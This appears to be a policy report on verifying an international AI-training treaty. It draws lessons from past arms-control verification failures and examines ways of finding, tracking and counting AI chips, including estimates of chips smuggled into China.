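Arms-control experts have long relied on similar arithmetic. The Mershon Center's *SALT II* (1979), a paper from Ohio State University on an earlier nuclear treaty, considers a new Soviet weapon that must pass through four visible stages: development, testing, production and deployment. If the United States had only a 50 per cent chance of noticing each stage, it would miss all four about 6 per cent of the time (0.5⁴). The Arms Control Association lists six things a state would have to conceal to carry out a secret nuclear test. Even a state that was very good at concealing each of them would have only about a 50 per cent chance of hiding one test and a 15 per cent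 chance of hiding three.

Both calculations treat the stages as independent, which favours the verifier, because a state that has bribed an inspector or found a blind spot in the monitoring may get through several stages the same way. The Mershon paper could also assume that a major weapons programme would take at least ten years, whereas a training run has fewer stages and may last only weeks.

A high chance of detection deters a state only if getting caught would hurt. In the simplest version, a violation does not pay if

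P × L > G,

where L is what the violator expects to lose if caught and G is what it expects to gain. With a 95 per cent chance of detection, the loss has to be only slightly larger than the gain. With a 20 per cent chance it has to be five times as large.

This version assumes that the violator keeps its gain even when caught. If detection comes early enough to stop the run, the violator gains only when it escapes, and the condition becomes

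P × L > (1 − P) × G.

If violations are detected early enough to deny the violator any gain, a penalty of about a nineteenth of the expected gain would be enough to deter them when the chance of detection is 95 per cent. When the chance is 20 per cent, the penalty would still have to be four times the gain, so early detection does little for a regime that seldom detects violations.

Inspectors cannot impose the penalty. The Heritage Foundation's *A Positive Compliance Regime for the INF Treaty* quotes the strategist Fred Iklé, who wrote in 1961 that the risk of discovery alone would not deter a violator. The violator also had to fear losing more from the victim's reaction than it had gained, and Iklé expected democratic governments to find it politically difficult to react. The Heritage Foundation argued that events had proved him right, because the United States had not reacted effectively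 to Soviet violations. The problem is greater for AI, because a government that hoped to control a superintelligence might put G so high that no believable sanction could match it, and then only stopping the run in time would work.

### Telling a fault from a violation

A record may fail a check because its owner falsified it, because a stray particle flipped a bit in a chip's memory, or because the checking software misclassified an unusual job. The failure alone does not show which of these happened.

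Suppose one honest record in a thousand fails for reasons like these. In the data centre described above, 3,800 checks would produce about four failures a year if the owner was honest, and about seven if it had carried out the forbidden run. An honest owner could easily have seven failures in a bad year. Ten times as many checks would produce about 38 failures for an honest owner and 68 for a dishonest one, a much clearer difference, but somebody would have to investigate all of them. Reducing the fault rate would help more. The parties would also need to test the equipment thoroughly before the treaty took effect to know what the normal rate was.

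If governments treat every failure as cheating, false accusations could destroy the treaty. But if they get used to dismissing failures, a violator can hide its cheating among them, and might even cause harmless faults on purpose so that the faults that conceal cheating look ordinary. In 1975 American officials suspected that the Soviet Union was using lasers to blind the satellites that monitored its missiles. They raised the matter with Moscow, and the cause turned out to be large fires along broken gas pipelines.

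Thomas Milburn and Kenneth Watman recommend this kind of inquiry in their Mershon Center paper. They did not think a state needed proof beyond reasonable doubt before it raised a suspicion. The other side's reply is also evidence, since an open answer makes a violation less likely and an evasive one makes it more likely. If the answer was unsatisfactory, the United States could demand that the Soviet Union correct the problem or threaten to suspend the matching limit on its own forces. American intelligence agencies also grade their findings as possible, probable, or actual violations. An AI treaty could attach a step to each grade, from a request for more records to a formal finding.

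Such an inquiry may take weeks. That is acceptable for a cluster of 16 chips, which would need years to reach the limit, but a large data centre could finish a forbidden run before the parties first meet. For large sites, the parties could agree in advance that the owner will switch off the suspect chips until inspectors have an explanation. Honest owners would then lose some working time to false alarms every year, which would give them a strong reason to keep the fault rate low.

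## Learning from arms-control treaties whose verification failed

Governments have tried to verify limits on weapons for more than fifty years, and some of their failures began with assumptions that drafters of AI treaties are now making. Four failures are directly relevant to AI: Iraq's secret nuclear programme, the Soviet biological weapons programme, A. Q. Khan's sales of nuclear technology, and a Russian missile that violated the INF Treaty. A joint American and Soviet experiment in 1988 was much more successful.

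### Iraq's undeclared programme

In 1969, Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. Each such state declares its nuclear material to the IAEA, which then checks the declaration. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning et al., 2010) distinguishes a correct declaration, in which everything declared is accounted for, from a complete one, which leaves nothing out. The IAEA had a duty to check both, but before 1991 it put almost all its effort into correctness.

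Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, lists the beliefs that experts think led negotiators to design the system this way. Negotiators expected national intelligence agencies to find secret plants and report them. They thought that most states could not master the whole process of making bomb material, that states would not accept far-reaching inspections, and that the IAEA had no good way of finding hidden plants anyway. Baker notes that the experts cite little evidence for these explanations. If the explanations are right, negotiators relied on a belief about intelligence agencies that proved false in Iraq, and on a belief about states' technical limits that became less sound as enrichment became cheaper.

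The rules left large gaps. Inspectors could normally visit only agreed points inside declared buildings. A state did not have to describe a new plant until 180 days before nuclear material entered it, so it could legally build one in secret. Nobody had to report exports of nuclear equipment to the IAEA. The agency could ask for a special inspection elsewhere, but officials had come to see such requests as confrontational.

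Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981. In *Revisiting Osirak*, Braut-Hegghammer concludes from Iraqi sources that the attack set off a covert weapons programme that had not existed before. According to The Independent (2021), the US State Department's intelligence branch correctly predicted that Iraq would spend years evading inspectors. The IAEA kept inspecting the Tuwaitha research centre twice a year. In *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*, Thorne (1992) estimates that the declared facilities took up little more than a quarter of the site. Iraq did some of its secret work in the buildings next door. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it also began a crash programme to make a bomb from the highly enriched uranium that the inspectors had been checking.

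The programme came to light only because Iraq lost the war that followed. In April 1991 the UN Security Council ordered it to declare its nuclear-weapons material and admit inspectors, and Iraq replied that it had none. Thorne, who led one of the inspection teams, describes how the evidence accumulated:

- In May, inspectors at a site called Tarmiya noticed an electricity supply far too large for the transformer factory that Iraq said it was.
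- Reconnaissance photographs then showed Iraqis digging up large metal discs. These were magnets for calutrons, which enrich uranium electromagnetically and which the United States had abandoned decades earlier as inefficient.
- Guards kept inspectors out of the camp where the magnets had gone. At another camp, where the inspectors arrived unannounced, they photographed nearly a hundred heavy vehicles loaded with the equipment.
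- In July, Iraq declared its enrichment work and nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported.

Iraq admitted in October that it had studied how to build a weapon. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), Iraq disclosed much more after Lieutenant-General Hussein Kamel left the country in August 1995. The IAEA concluded in 1997 that there was no indication Iraq had produced a weapon, according to Dillon's *L'AIEA en Iraq* (2002).

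The main fix was the Additional Protocol, whose model text the IAEA's board approved in May 1997. It gives inspectors access to every building on a declared site, more information about a state's nuclear industry, and a way to request access elsewhere. An IAEA article argues that with these powers in 1991, inspectors could have prevented most of the secret work at Tuwaitha. That is plausible for Tuwaitha, but inspectors would have needed a reason to go to Tarmiya before they could use the same powers there. Baker finds that such reasons come mostly from national intelligence agencies. In three of the four states where the IAEA has investigated secret nuclear facilities, it acted mainly on tips from these agencies.

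The Protocol is also voluntary. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation counts 138 states that had implemented it by December 2021. Rosenthal and colleagues list Algeria, Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Iran and Mexico as states with more than one nuclear facility that had not adopted it by 2009. They also note that Iraq, as a defeated country, could not influence the IAEA's discussions. If the United States or China were caught breaking an AI treaty, that country would help decide how to fix the treaty.

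### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it created no inspection body. A state that suspected another of violating it could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Harack and colleagues explain that states accepted the convention without verification partly because the great powers doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten them. The United States had renounced its own biological weapons in 1969, and President Nixon reportedly thought nuclear retaliation was a sufficient deterrent. Inspectors would also have had to examine the civilian biotechnology industry, including its trade secrets.

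The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons programme. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, an organisation founded in the early 1970s that officially made medicines and vaccines. Together with the military laboratories, it came to employ tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. When American officials raised the outbreak with Moscow the following year, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, which some Western scientists found plausible. The convention gave other countries no right to inspect the plant, so they could not establish the cause.

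Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the Soviet biological weapons programme. The British and American governments pressed the Soviet leadership in private, and President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992, seventeen years after the Biological Weapons Convention took effect. A team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson later showed that most victims of the 1979 Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of a military biological plant.

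The exposure of the Soviet biological weapons programme changed little. Britain, the United States and Russia agreed in 1992 to visit one another's sites, but the visits stopped within a few years and never reached Russia's military laboratories. Negotiators spent six years on a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected their draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose commercial and defence secrets.

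The MIRI draft treaty relies partly on whistleblowers, but the Soviet programme ran for about fifteen years before a senior scientist told a foreign government about it, even though a great many people knew enough to be suspicious. An AI project might employ far fewer people. They would probably find it easier to contact foreigners than Soviet scientists did, although a government that expected leaks could restrict their travel and communications.

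### The Khan network

A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands in the 1970s for a subcontractor of the centrifuge maker URENCO. He took centrifuge designs back to Pakistan, where he led the country's uranium enrichment programme. From about 1987, he and a group of private suppliers sold centrifuge technology to Iran, and later to North Korea and Libya. Libya also received a bomb design. A factory in Malaysia made parts, a businessman in Dubai arranged shipments, and engineers in Europe supplied expertise.

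The non-proliferation system assumed that governments would control the dangerous technology on their territory. Pakistan had never joined the NPT, so the IAEA had no right to inspect its whole nuclear industry. Iran and Libya had joined, but they secretly bought nuclear technology from Pakistan's best-known nuclear scientist. The Pakistani government said it had not authorised the sales, and historians still disagree about how much its military leaders knew. Pakistan either could not control the scientist or chose not to, and both possibilities are a problem for a treaty that relies on governments to control the technology.

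American and British intelligence agencies followed the network for several years before moving against it. In October 2003 they had a ship called the *BBC China* diverted to Italy, where officials removed centrifuge parts bound for Libya. Libya gave up its weapons programme that December. Khan confessed on television in February 2004, and the president pardoned him the next day.

UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in April 2004, obliges every state to outlaw the acquisition of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons by non-state groups, and to control exports of the materials and equipment needed to make them. A committee reviews states' reports about themselves but has no inspectors. The resolution therefore depends on domestic control, which had failed in Pakistan.

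### Russia's 9M729 missile

The INF Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Its on-site inspections ended in 2001, as planned, after which each side relied on satellites and other intelligence. The treaty allowed missiles meant for ships or aircraft to be tested beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher on land. In November 2018, Daniel Coats, then the US Director of National Intelligence, described how Russia had used this exception to disguise a new missile, the 9M729. Russia tested it well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then at less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Each test looked legal, but together they helped Russia develop a mobile missile with a banned range.

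American officials date the first flight tests to about 2008. The United States raised the missile with Russia in 2013 and publicly accused it of a violation in 2014. Baker finds no other allegation of a secret and serious violation across the three American-Russian treaties with extensive verification, and tentatively judges that American monitoring was adequate. Detection did not bring Russia back into compliance. Russia first denied that the missile existed, then said its range was only 480 kilometres. It also accused the United States of breaking the treaty with missile-defence launchers in Romania. The United States imposed sanctions on two Russian manufacturers. Russia deployed the missile anyway, and the United States left the treaty in August 2019.

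Paul Nitze wanted verification to detect violations early enough for a response. Russia kept its missile even though the United States had six years to respond between its first complaint and its withdrawal from the INF Treaty.

### Measuring each other's explosions

The United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty in 1974 that limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but it did not take effect until 1990, largely because they disagreed about how to measure the explosions. Seismologists estimate the size of an explosion from the strength of the waves it sends through the ground. The rock beneath the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan carried these waves better than the rock in Nevada, so a Soviet explosion looked larger than an American one of the same size. Analysts who did not correct enough for this difference overestimated the size of Soviet tests, and the Reagan administration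 accused Moscow of likely violations.

The Americans wanted to measure explosions on site with a cable in a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and how fast the cable shortens indicates the explosion's size. Soviet officials preferred seismic measurements. In the Joint Verification Experiment, the two countries tried both methods. Soviet scientists helped measure an American explosion in Nevada in August 1988, and American scientists helped measure a Soviet one in Kazakhstan in September. Engineers added a device to the equipment to block signals that might have revealed the weapon's design. The governments signed new verification rules in June 1990, and the treaty took effect that December.

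The experiment had the narrow purpose of agreeing on how to measure one physical quantity at a declared explosion. It would not have helped anyone find a secret explosion. In an AI version, two states might run a training job of an agreed size and compare their instruments' readings. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, discusses how to conduct verification research that both countries would trust.

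### Four kinds of failure

The four failures differ in kind, so no single improvement would have prevented them all:

| Case | Kind of failure | Time until exposure | What exposed it | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | Undeclared sites | About 10 years | Inspections after a war, guided by intelligence | Additional Protocol |
| Soviet biological weapons | No inspection | About 15 years | A defector | Brief exchange of visits |
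| Khan network | Private actors | About 16 years | Intelligence agencies | Resolution 1540 |
| 9M729 missile | Detection without response | About 5 years from first flight tests | Intelligence agencies | Nothing; the treaty ended |

Routine inspections exposed none of the four violations, and national intelligence agencies helped expose all four. A treaty body without its own intelligence would depend on what its members chose to share. Members might withhold a tip to protect a source, and if they did share one, other states might dismiss it as propaganda.

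The nuclear system survived despite being slow because building a bomb was slow too. Baker cites a count of seven states that pursued nuclear weapons while belonging to the NPT. None acquired one as a member; North Korea withdrew before acquiring one. A forbidden training run may last only weeks, so an AI treaty could not work with delays like those in the table.

These cases may also give too favourable a picture, because the table cannot include violations that nobody discovered. South Africa built seven nuclear devices in the 1980s, before it joined the NPT, and had secretly dismantled them by 1991, but announced this only in 1993, according to SIPRI (2023). Baker thinks few nuclear secrets of this size remain, because a state that wants its bomb to deter enemies or win prestige usually makes sure others know about it. That reasoning applies poorly to AI, because a state that used a forbidden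 model for research or spying would gain little from announcing it.

### Is nuclear arms control a fair model?

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The critics it cites point out that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, whereas AI has uses throughout the economy. AI is also hard to detect, private companies lead its development, it changes quickly, and experts disagree about its dangers. No event has created a shared sense of danger like the one that followed Hiroshima.

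*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that nuclear verification works because experts can check physical measurements against objective standards, while AI has no comparable method for detecting a harmful outcome in advance. Researchers who study the inner workings of models cannot yet produce evidence that all experts would accept. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) adds that fission requires rare materials and complex infrastructure, while a model spreads easily once someone releases its parameters. It concludes that traditional treaties may be too slow.

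Baker is more optimistic, at least about training that needs thousands of specialised chips. He argues that suitable preparation would reduce each of the objections that states raised to nuclear inspections, such as espionage, cost and the lack of legal precedent, to a level that states have accepted before. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, told each other where their nuclear missile bases were. The preparation would be substantial, since engineers would have to develop affordable ways to check chips without exposing private data, and states would have to set up a limited inspection system that they could expand later. Baker did most of this research as a contractor for OpenAI's policy team.

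He also finds that the strongest verification system for each type of nuclear treaty has had no known major failure. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, as he partly acknowledges, because few states have tested those systems. Iran is the only state known to have pursued a weapon while applying the Additional Protocol. The IAEA discovered undeclared nuclear activity in Iran but could not establish the details.

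Harack and colleagues consider a more pessimistic reading of the record, that states have never significantly restrained an important military technology that had no substitute. On this reading, biological and chemical weapons were easier to give up because the great powers had nuclear weapons. If governments come to see advanced AI as irreplaceable, even good verification may not persuade them to accept limits.

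Hatz replies to the critics that an analogy can be useful even when the two technologies differ, because it can supply concepts such as deterrence and show which policies are unlikely to work. This is a reasonable defence of studying nuclear history, but it does not show that an AI treaty would succeed. The analogy is strongest for counting chips and weakest for judging what a model can do, so it is more useful to consider the four kinds of failure separately.

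### How AI changes the odds

Undeclared AI sites may be harder to find than undeclared nuclear sites. Inspectors found uranium particles at suspect sites in Iran, but chips leave no such traces. A large data centre does use a lot of electricity, as Iraq's uranium enrichment site at Tarmiya did, but Wasil and colleagues point out that a state could hide this by placing the data centre inside a power plant.

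The supply chain favours the verifier because, as Baker notes, chip production is far more concentrated than the supply of uranium and the equipment to process it. Harack and colleagues add that if inspectors know how many chips exist, each one they account for leaves fewer for a secret project. This works only if the count is complete. Iraq's 400 tonnes of uranium came partly from abroad and partly from its own fertiliser production, and much of it was in forms to which full safeguards did not yet apply. An AI treaty would create a similar gap if it ignored gaming processors or chips sold before it took effect. It should not ignore older chips either, since a state that cares little about cost can use inefficient equipment, as Iraq did with calutrons.

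Drafters of AI treaties could copy two of the reforms made after Iraq. Owners should report a data centre when they plan it, and inspectors should be able to enter every building on a declared site.

AI shares the features of biology that made inspections hard to negotiate. The same laboratory or data centre can do both harmless and dangerous work, and inspectors might see valuable trade secrets. But the great powers accepted a ban on biological weapons without verification partly because they did not expect to need such weapons. They are unlikely to be as relaxed about AI, so they may refuse to sign an unverified treaty, or sign one after a crisis and continue the banned work in secret.

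Baker proposes starting with modest inspections and expanding them. All the strongest nuclear systems grew out of weaker ones, and the IAEA made changes fastest where its existing agreements already allowed them. Changes that every national legislature had to ratify took years longer. An AI treaty could therefore let its governing body approve new inspection methods by vote. But gradual improvement depends on the early failures being survivable, which supporters of a ban on superintelligence cannot safely assume.

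**Private actors.** Even with designs in hand, A. Q. Khan's customers still had to obtain centrifuges, and intelligence agencies could intercept the shipments. A model's parameters are closer to a finished product. A thief can send them abroad over a network, and the recipient needs chips only to run or modify the model. Companies also hold much of the most sensitive AI technology, whereas governments controlled most nuclear weapons work from the start. The risk is smaller for training a frontier model from scratch, because a private group would still have to acquire thousands of chips.

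With AI, governments seem more likely to detect a violation without responding to it, because the violation may be complete before they agree that it happened. Russia could dispute a missile's range for years, and a state accused of illegal training could likewise dispute what its chips had been computing. Inspectors can watch a missile being destroyed, but Harack and colleagues warn that it is extremely difficult to prove that nobody has copied a piece of data, and a model's parameters are data. A government that agreed to delete a forbidden model could therefore keep a copy.

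## Finding the chips and keeping track of them

Inspectors can monitor only the AI chips they know about. Finding them all looks feasible because few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) list the bottlenecks in *How to Catch a GPU*. The Dutch company ASML makes all the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits onto silicon. Three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make high-bandwidth memory, which supplies an AI chip with data fast enough to keep it busy. TSMC dominates both the manufacture of the processors and the packaging step that joins them to memory. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a secret factory for frontier chips infeasible today because it would be too large and complex.

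Inspectors at a handful of factories could record each new chip and track it to a monitored data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if this worked, states would have to search for hidden chips only once, when the treaty took effect. They still expect this search to be the first part of enforcement to fail as dangerous training comes to need less compute, because it could then be done at smaller sites, which are harder to find. The eight proposals they reviewed focus more on monitoring declared chips than on finding hidden ones.

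Large data centres are also easy to spot because they use so much electricity. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts around the clock. The MIRI draft compares a site with hundreds of thousands of chips to a small city, and notes that transmission lines for loads of this size are visible even in public satellite images.

### What each method can see

Scher and Thiergart propose tracking chips through the supply chain instead of searching for secret data centres, partly because several modest sites might together be able to train one model. The verifier would collect sales records from chip designers, server makers and distributors, then compare them with what owners had declared. Koopmanschap and Barten, using counts by the research group Epoch AI, report that public sources link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think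 further work could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for.

Knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is. Epoch AI's catalogue of frontier data centres located only 15 per cent of the 20.2 million chips, though it covered only large sites. Customs records could fill some of the gap. Wasil and colleagues suggest looking for regions that import far more chips than their declared data centres need. But customs records omit chips that a country makes for itself, and buyers can use shell companies to hide who they are.

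Mandatory declarations should identify most commercial chips quickly, since owners could go on using them for permitted work. The MIRI draft would require registration of clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. Most chips are in relatively few large facilities, so the early deadlines matter most. Governments could also buy chips from small owners or offer them cheap electricity in a monitored facility. But a government with a secret project would not declare it, so other states would have to check the declarations against their own evidence.

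Satellites can provide some of that evidence, mainly by showing how a building gets rid of its heat. Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that 10,000 H100s fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres but need cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which look odd on a building that small. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of air cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and a hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. In one test, a classifier built by the researcher Joshua Clymer found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed the four smaller ones. Four sites is a tiny sample, though, and intelligence agencies may have better methods than anyone has published.

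Electricity records have a similar limit, because a data centre's demand is unusually steady through the day and night, like that of an aluminium smelter, a paper mill or a cryptocurrency mine. The MIRI team would send inspectors to every site with anomalously high consumption, including smelters. That might be practical for loads of 10 megawatts, but not for loads of 100 kilowatts, enough for about 100 H100s, because millions of ordinary commercial customers use about as much.

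Spies and whistleblowers can reveal sites that look ordinary from outside. Baker and colleagues say these methods are among the most readily available because they need no new technology, but that their effectiveness is unclear. It depends largely on how many people know about the project and how loyal they are, and a small cluster needs few staff. The MIRI draft offers whistleblowers and their families asylum. Its drafters also considered paying them, but thought states might see this as rewarding their citizens for defecting. Wasil and colleagues point to an American programme that gives people who report securities fraud 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting penalties.

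A challenge inspection can settle whether a suspected site is a large data centre, since anyone who walks into one will recognise it. The MIRI draft gives the host state 24 hours to open the site. Until then, other states may watch it and search people and vehicles leaving it. But the draft allows at most 20 inspections a year in any one country, and the world has an estimated 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 100 kilowatts, so inspectors would need good tips to choose among them. They would also have to look inside declared data centres, where, as Baker points out, an owner might keep unreported chips in rooms that supposedly hold none.

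Chips could also report their own location. In the scheme Scher and Thiergart describe, a chip answers messages from servers at known places around the world. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply shows that the chip is within a certain distance. The check may reveal only a general area, which could make it easier for states to accept. It depends on a secret key inside the chip, and anyone who extracted the key could make another device answer in the chip's place. A disconnected chip doesn't answer, so the verifier learns that it is missing but not where it is.

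Senator Tom Cotton's Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, proposed requiring a location check on advanced chips that American companies export. The bill did not cover chips that stay in the United States, but a treaty would have to, because China would want to locate those as well. Chipmakers could add location tracking to existing chips through a software update, but the MIRI draft notes that owners could decline to install it.

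The MIRI team rated how useful each method would be when one state checks on another:

| Method | 100,000 H100s | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply-chain records | Very | Very | Very | Very | Very |
| Mandatory declarations | Very | Very | Very | Very | Very |
| Satellites and aircraft | Very | Very | Somewhat | No | No |
| Electricity monitoring | Very | Very | No | No | No |
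| Spies and interviews | Somewhat | Somewhat | Somewhat | Somewhat | Somewhat |
| Whistleblowers | Very | Very | Very | Very | Very |
| Inspections | Very | Very | Very | Very | Somewhat |
| Location tracking by software update | No | No | No | Somewhat | Somewhat |

These ratings are judgements that nobody has tested under a treaty. Below 1,000 chips, they depend almost entirely on paperwork and on people willing to talk. The rating for supply-chain records at the smallest sizes seems too high, given how many chips have already got past American export controls.

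### Chips that have already gone missing

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. These restrictions are the closest thing to a real test of chip tracking. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000 (CNAS 2025).

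Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the total smuggled through the end of 2025 at about 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of China's compute and 3 per cent of the world's. The estimate is higher than the CNAS figure partly because it covers another year and partly because smugglers had moved to more powerful chips.

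Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways. It added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say were smuggled, about 280,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling, which gave a median of 530,000. It also multiplied the likely number of sellers in China by the likely volume each one handled, which gave 700,000. The first calculation depends heavily on the share of smuggling that is detected, which Epoch AI assumed was about 25 per cent, with a range of 10 to 80 per cent. It based this assumption partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, so better evidence could change the estimate considerably.

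Two cases account for most of the alleged losses. American prosecutors have charged several employees of Supermicro, a server maker, over the diversion of $2.5 billion in Nvidia hardware through a front company. The indictment alleges that servers worth $510 million reached China in April and May 2025. The other case concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. According to press reports, it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The reports do not establish that the missing 50,000 went to China. A much smaller case, involving 1,776 H100s, has led to a plea deal.

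Trade records show a similar pattern. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, traced 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026. Investigators can evidently use public records to find purchases of a few dozen chips, but they have found only a small part of the trade this way, and only after it took place.

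The export controls are an imperfect guide to how well a treaty would work. Selling smuggled AI chips is legal inside China, and American officials cannot search Chinese data centres. A treaty would oblige China to find the chips and admit inspectors. Many of the chips are probably in commercial data centres whose owners would declare them. But a government that wanted to hide chips would have far more resources than a smuggler, and could begin before the treaty took effect.

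Other states would also struggle to know whether China's declaration was complete. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* compares two estimates of the country's total. Counting chips gave 2.7 million H100-equivalents, and estimating how much computing its AI industry needs gave 2.8 million. The estimates are close for such rough methods, and the second involved a lot of guesswork, but they still differ by 100,000 H100-equivalents.

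### How many clusters could the missing chips fill?

The smallest cluster above the MIRI draft's limit has 17 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled chips would fill

660,000 ÷ 17 ≈ 38,800 clusters.

Its low and high estimates give about 17,000 and 94,000 sites. At the draft's limit of 20 challenge inspections a year, visiting 38,800 sites would take more than 1,900 years.

A violator would probably choose larger clusters, since 17 chips would need years to complete a forbidden run. The table shows how the same 660,000 chips could be divided, with the time each cluster would need for 10²⁴ FLOP at 40 per cent utilisation:

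| Chips in each cluster | Number of clusters | Time for a forbidden run | Visible to satellites? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 38,800 | Nearly 5 years | No |
| 100 | 6,600 | 10 months | No |
| 1,000 | 660 | 29 days | Doubtful |
| 10,000 | 66 | 3 days | Mostly, unless concealed |
| 100,000 | 6 | 7 hours | Yes, though concealment is possible |

Clusters of about 1,000 chips are the most troublesome, because they are hard to see and need only a month. To be sure that nobody had enough missing chips to build one, inspectors would have to account for all but 1,000 of the world's 20.2 million chips, or 99.995 per cent. No published estimate suggests that they could. A limit of 16 chips is still useful against companies and universities, which have reasons to obey the law, but the known methods can't verify that a government determined to hide chips is complying with it.

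### How long could a secret data centre last?

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has designed a US-China agreement called Plan A, under which both countries would keep developing AI at a controlled pace. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports the group's estimate that the two governments could track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips. The remaining 1.5 per cent of today's 20.2 million chips would be about 300,000.

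The group also estimated how much of the world's AI compute China could hide without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation, if it began diverting chips a year before the deal. The 80 per cent range, quoted in a reader's comment on AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, is 0.1 to 1.4 per cent. The estimate assumes that American officials do their job well. The group says that its members had different intuitions about secret projects and that it remains substantially uncertain.

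Such figures describe how much a state could hide at the start, but how long it could keep the secret is harder to estimate. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* argues that a combination of methods would make a scattered operation highly unlikely to stay secret. Koopmanschap and Barten are less confident. They think nobody could rule out even a carefully hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they consider the upper end difficult to hide.

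In one smuggling case, Epoch AI notes a long gap between the US Commerce Department's hold on Supermicro's shipments to the front company and the public indictment. This is a little evidence that officials may suspect a violation well before they can prove it to anyone else. Under a treaty, they would have to persuade other governments.

How much a delay matters depends on the treaty. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project with 1.5 per cent of the compute would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. It also estimates that a tenfold cut in compute would slow a runaway acceleration of AI research about sixfold. If that is right, inspectors would have years to find the secret project.

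A ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP gives inspectors much less time. Suppose a search found half of all hidden clusters within a year, with an equal chance of discovery each month. It would find only about 6 per cent in the first month, by which time a cluster of 1,000 chips could have finished a forbidden run. The inspectors would not have prevented that run, though it might be harmless if the limit still had a good safety margin.

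### Chips that China makes for itself

TSMC's dominance gives a treaty little control over chips that China makes itself. Huawei designs the Ascend AI chips, and the Chinese manufacturer SMIC produces processors for them. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, makes deliberately generous assumptions about Huawei's output: 800,000 chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. Even so, Huawei would supply only about 5 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025 and 2 per cent in 2027.

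SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* is more optimistic about Huawei's output. It calculates that SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend processor dies a year if it used all its advanced capacity for them. But a die is only the bare silicon, and a finished AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI expects memory to be Huawei's main constraint at first. It estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2026, but will have only 11 times as much by 2028 as Chinese production grows. By then, Huawei's larger problem would be the performance of each chip.

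These comparisons help show who is winning the race, but inspectors have to count chips. If Huawei made two million in 2026 and 1 per cent went unrecorded, 20,000 chips would be unaccounted for. A treaty would therefore need inspectors in Chinese factories from the beginning, as well as at TSMC. If China refused to admit them, other countries could still withhold memory and manufacturing equipment, but withholding memory will have less effect as China makes more of its own.

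The number of chips to track is rising quickly elsewhere too. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs, the AI chips it makes with Google. Their combined computing power equals that of two million H100s, three times the median estimate for all the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025. If sales keep growing at this rate and the same share of new chips goes unrecorded, the computing power that goes missing each year will grow at the same rate.

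## Checking whether compute still measures capability

A treaty that counts chips works only while dangerous capabilities need many chips, wired together, for a long time. Three developments are making this less true. Better algorithms and data reduce the compute a given capability needs. New training methods let developers spread one run over distant sites. And developers now get more of a model's ability from computing done after the main training run, which a limit on training may not cover.

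### How fast the compute requirement falls

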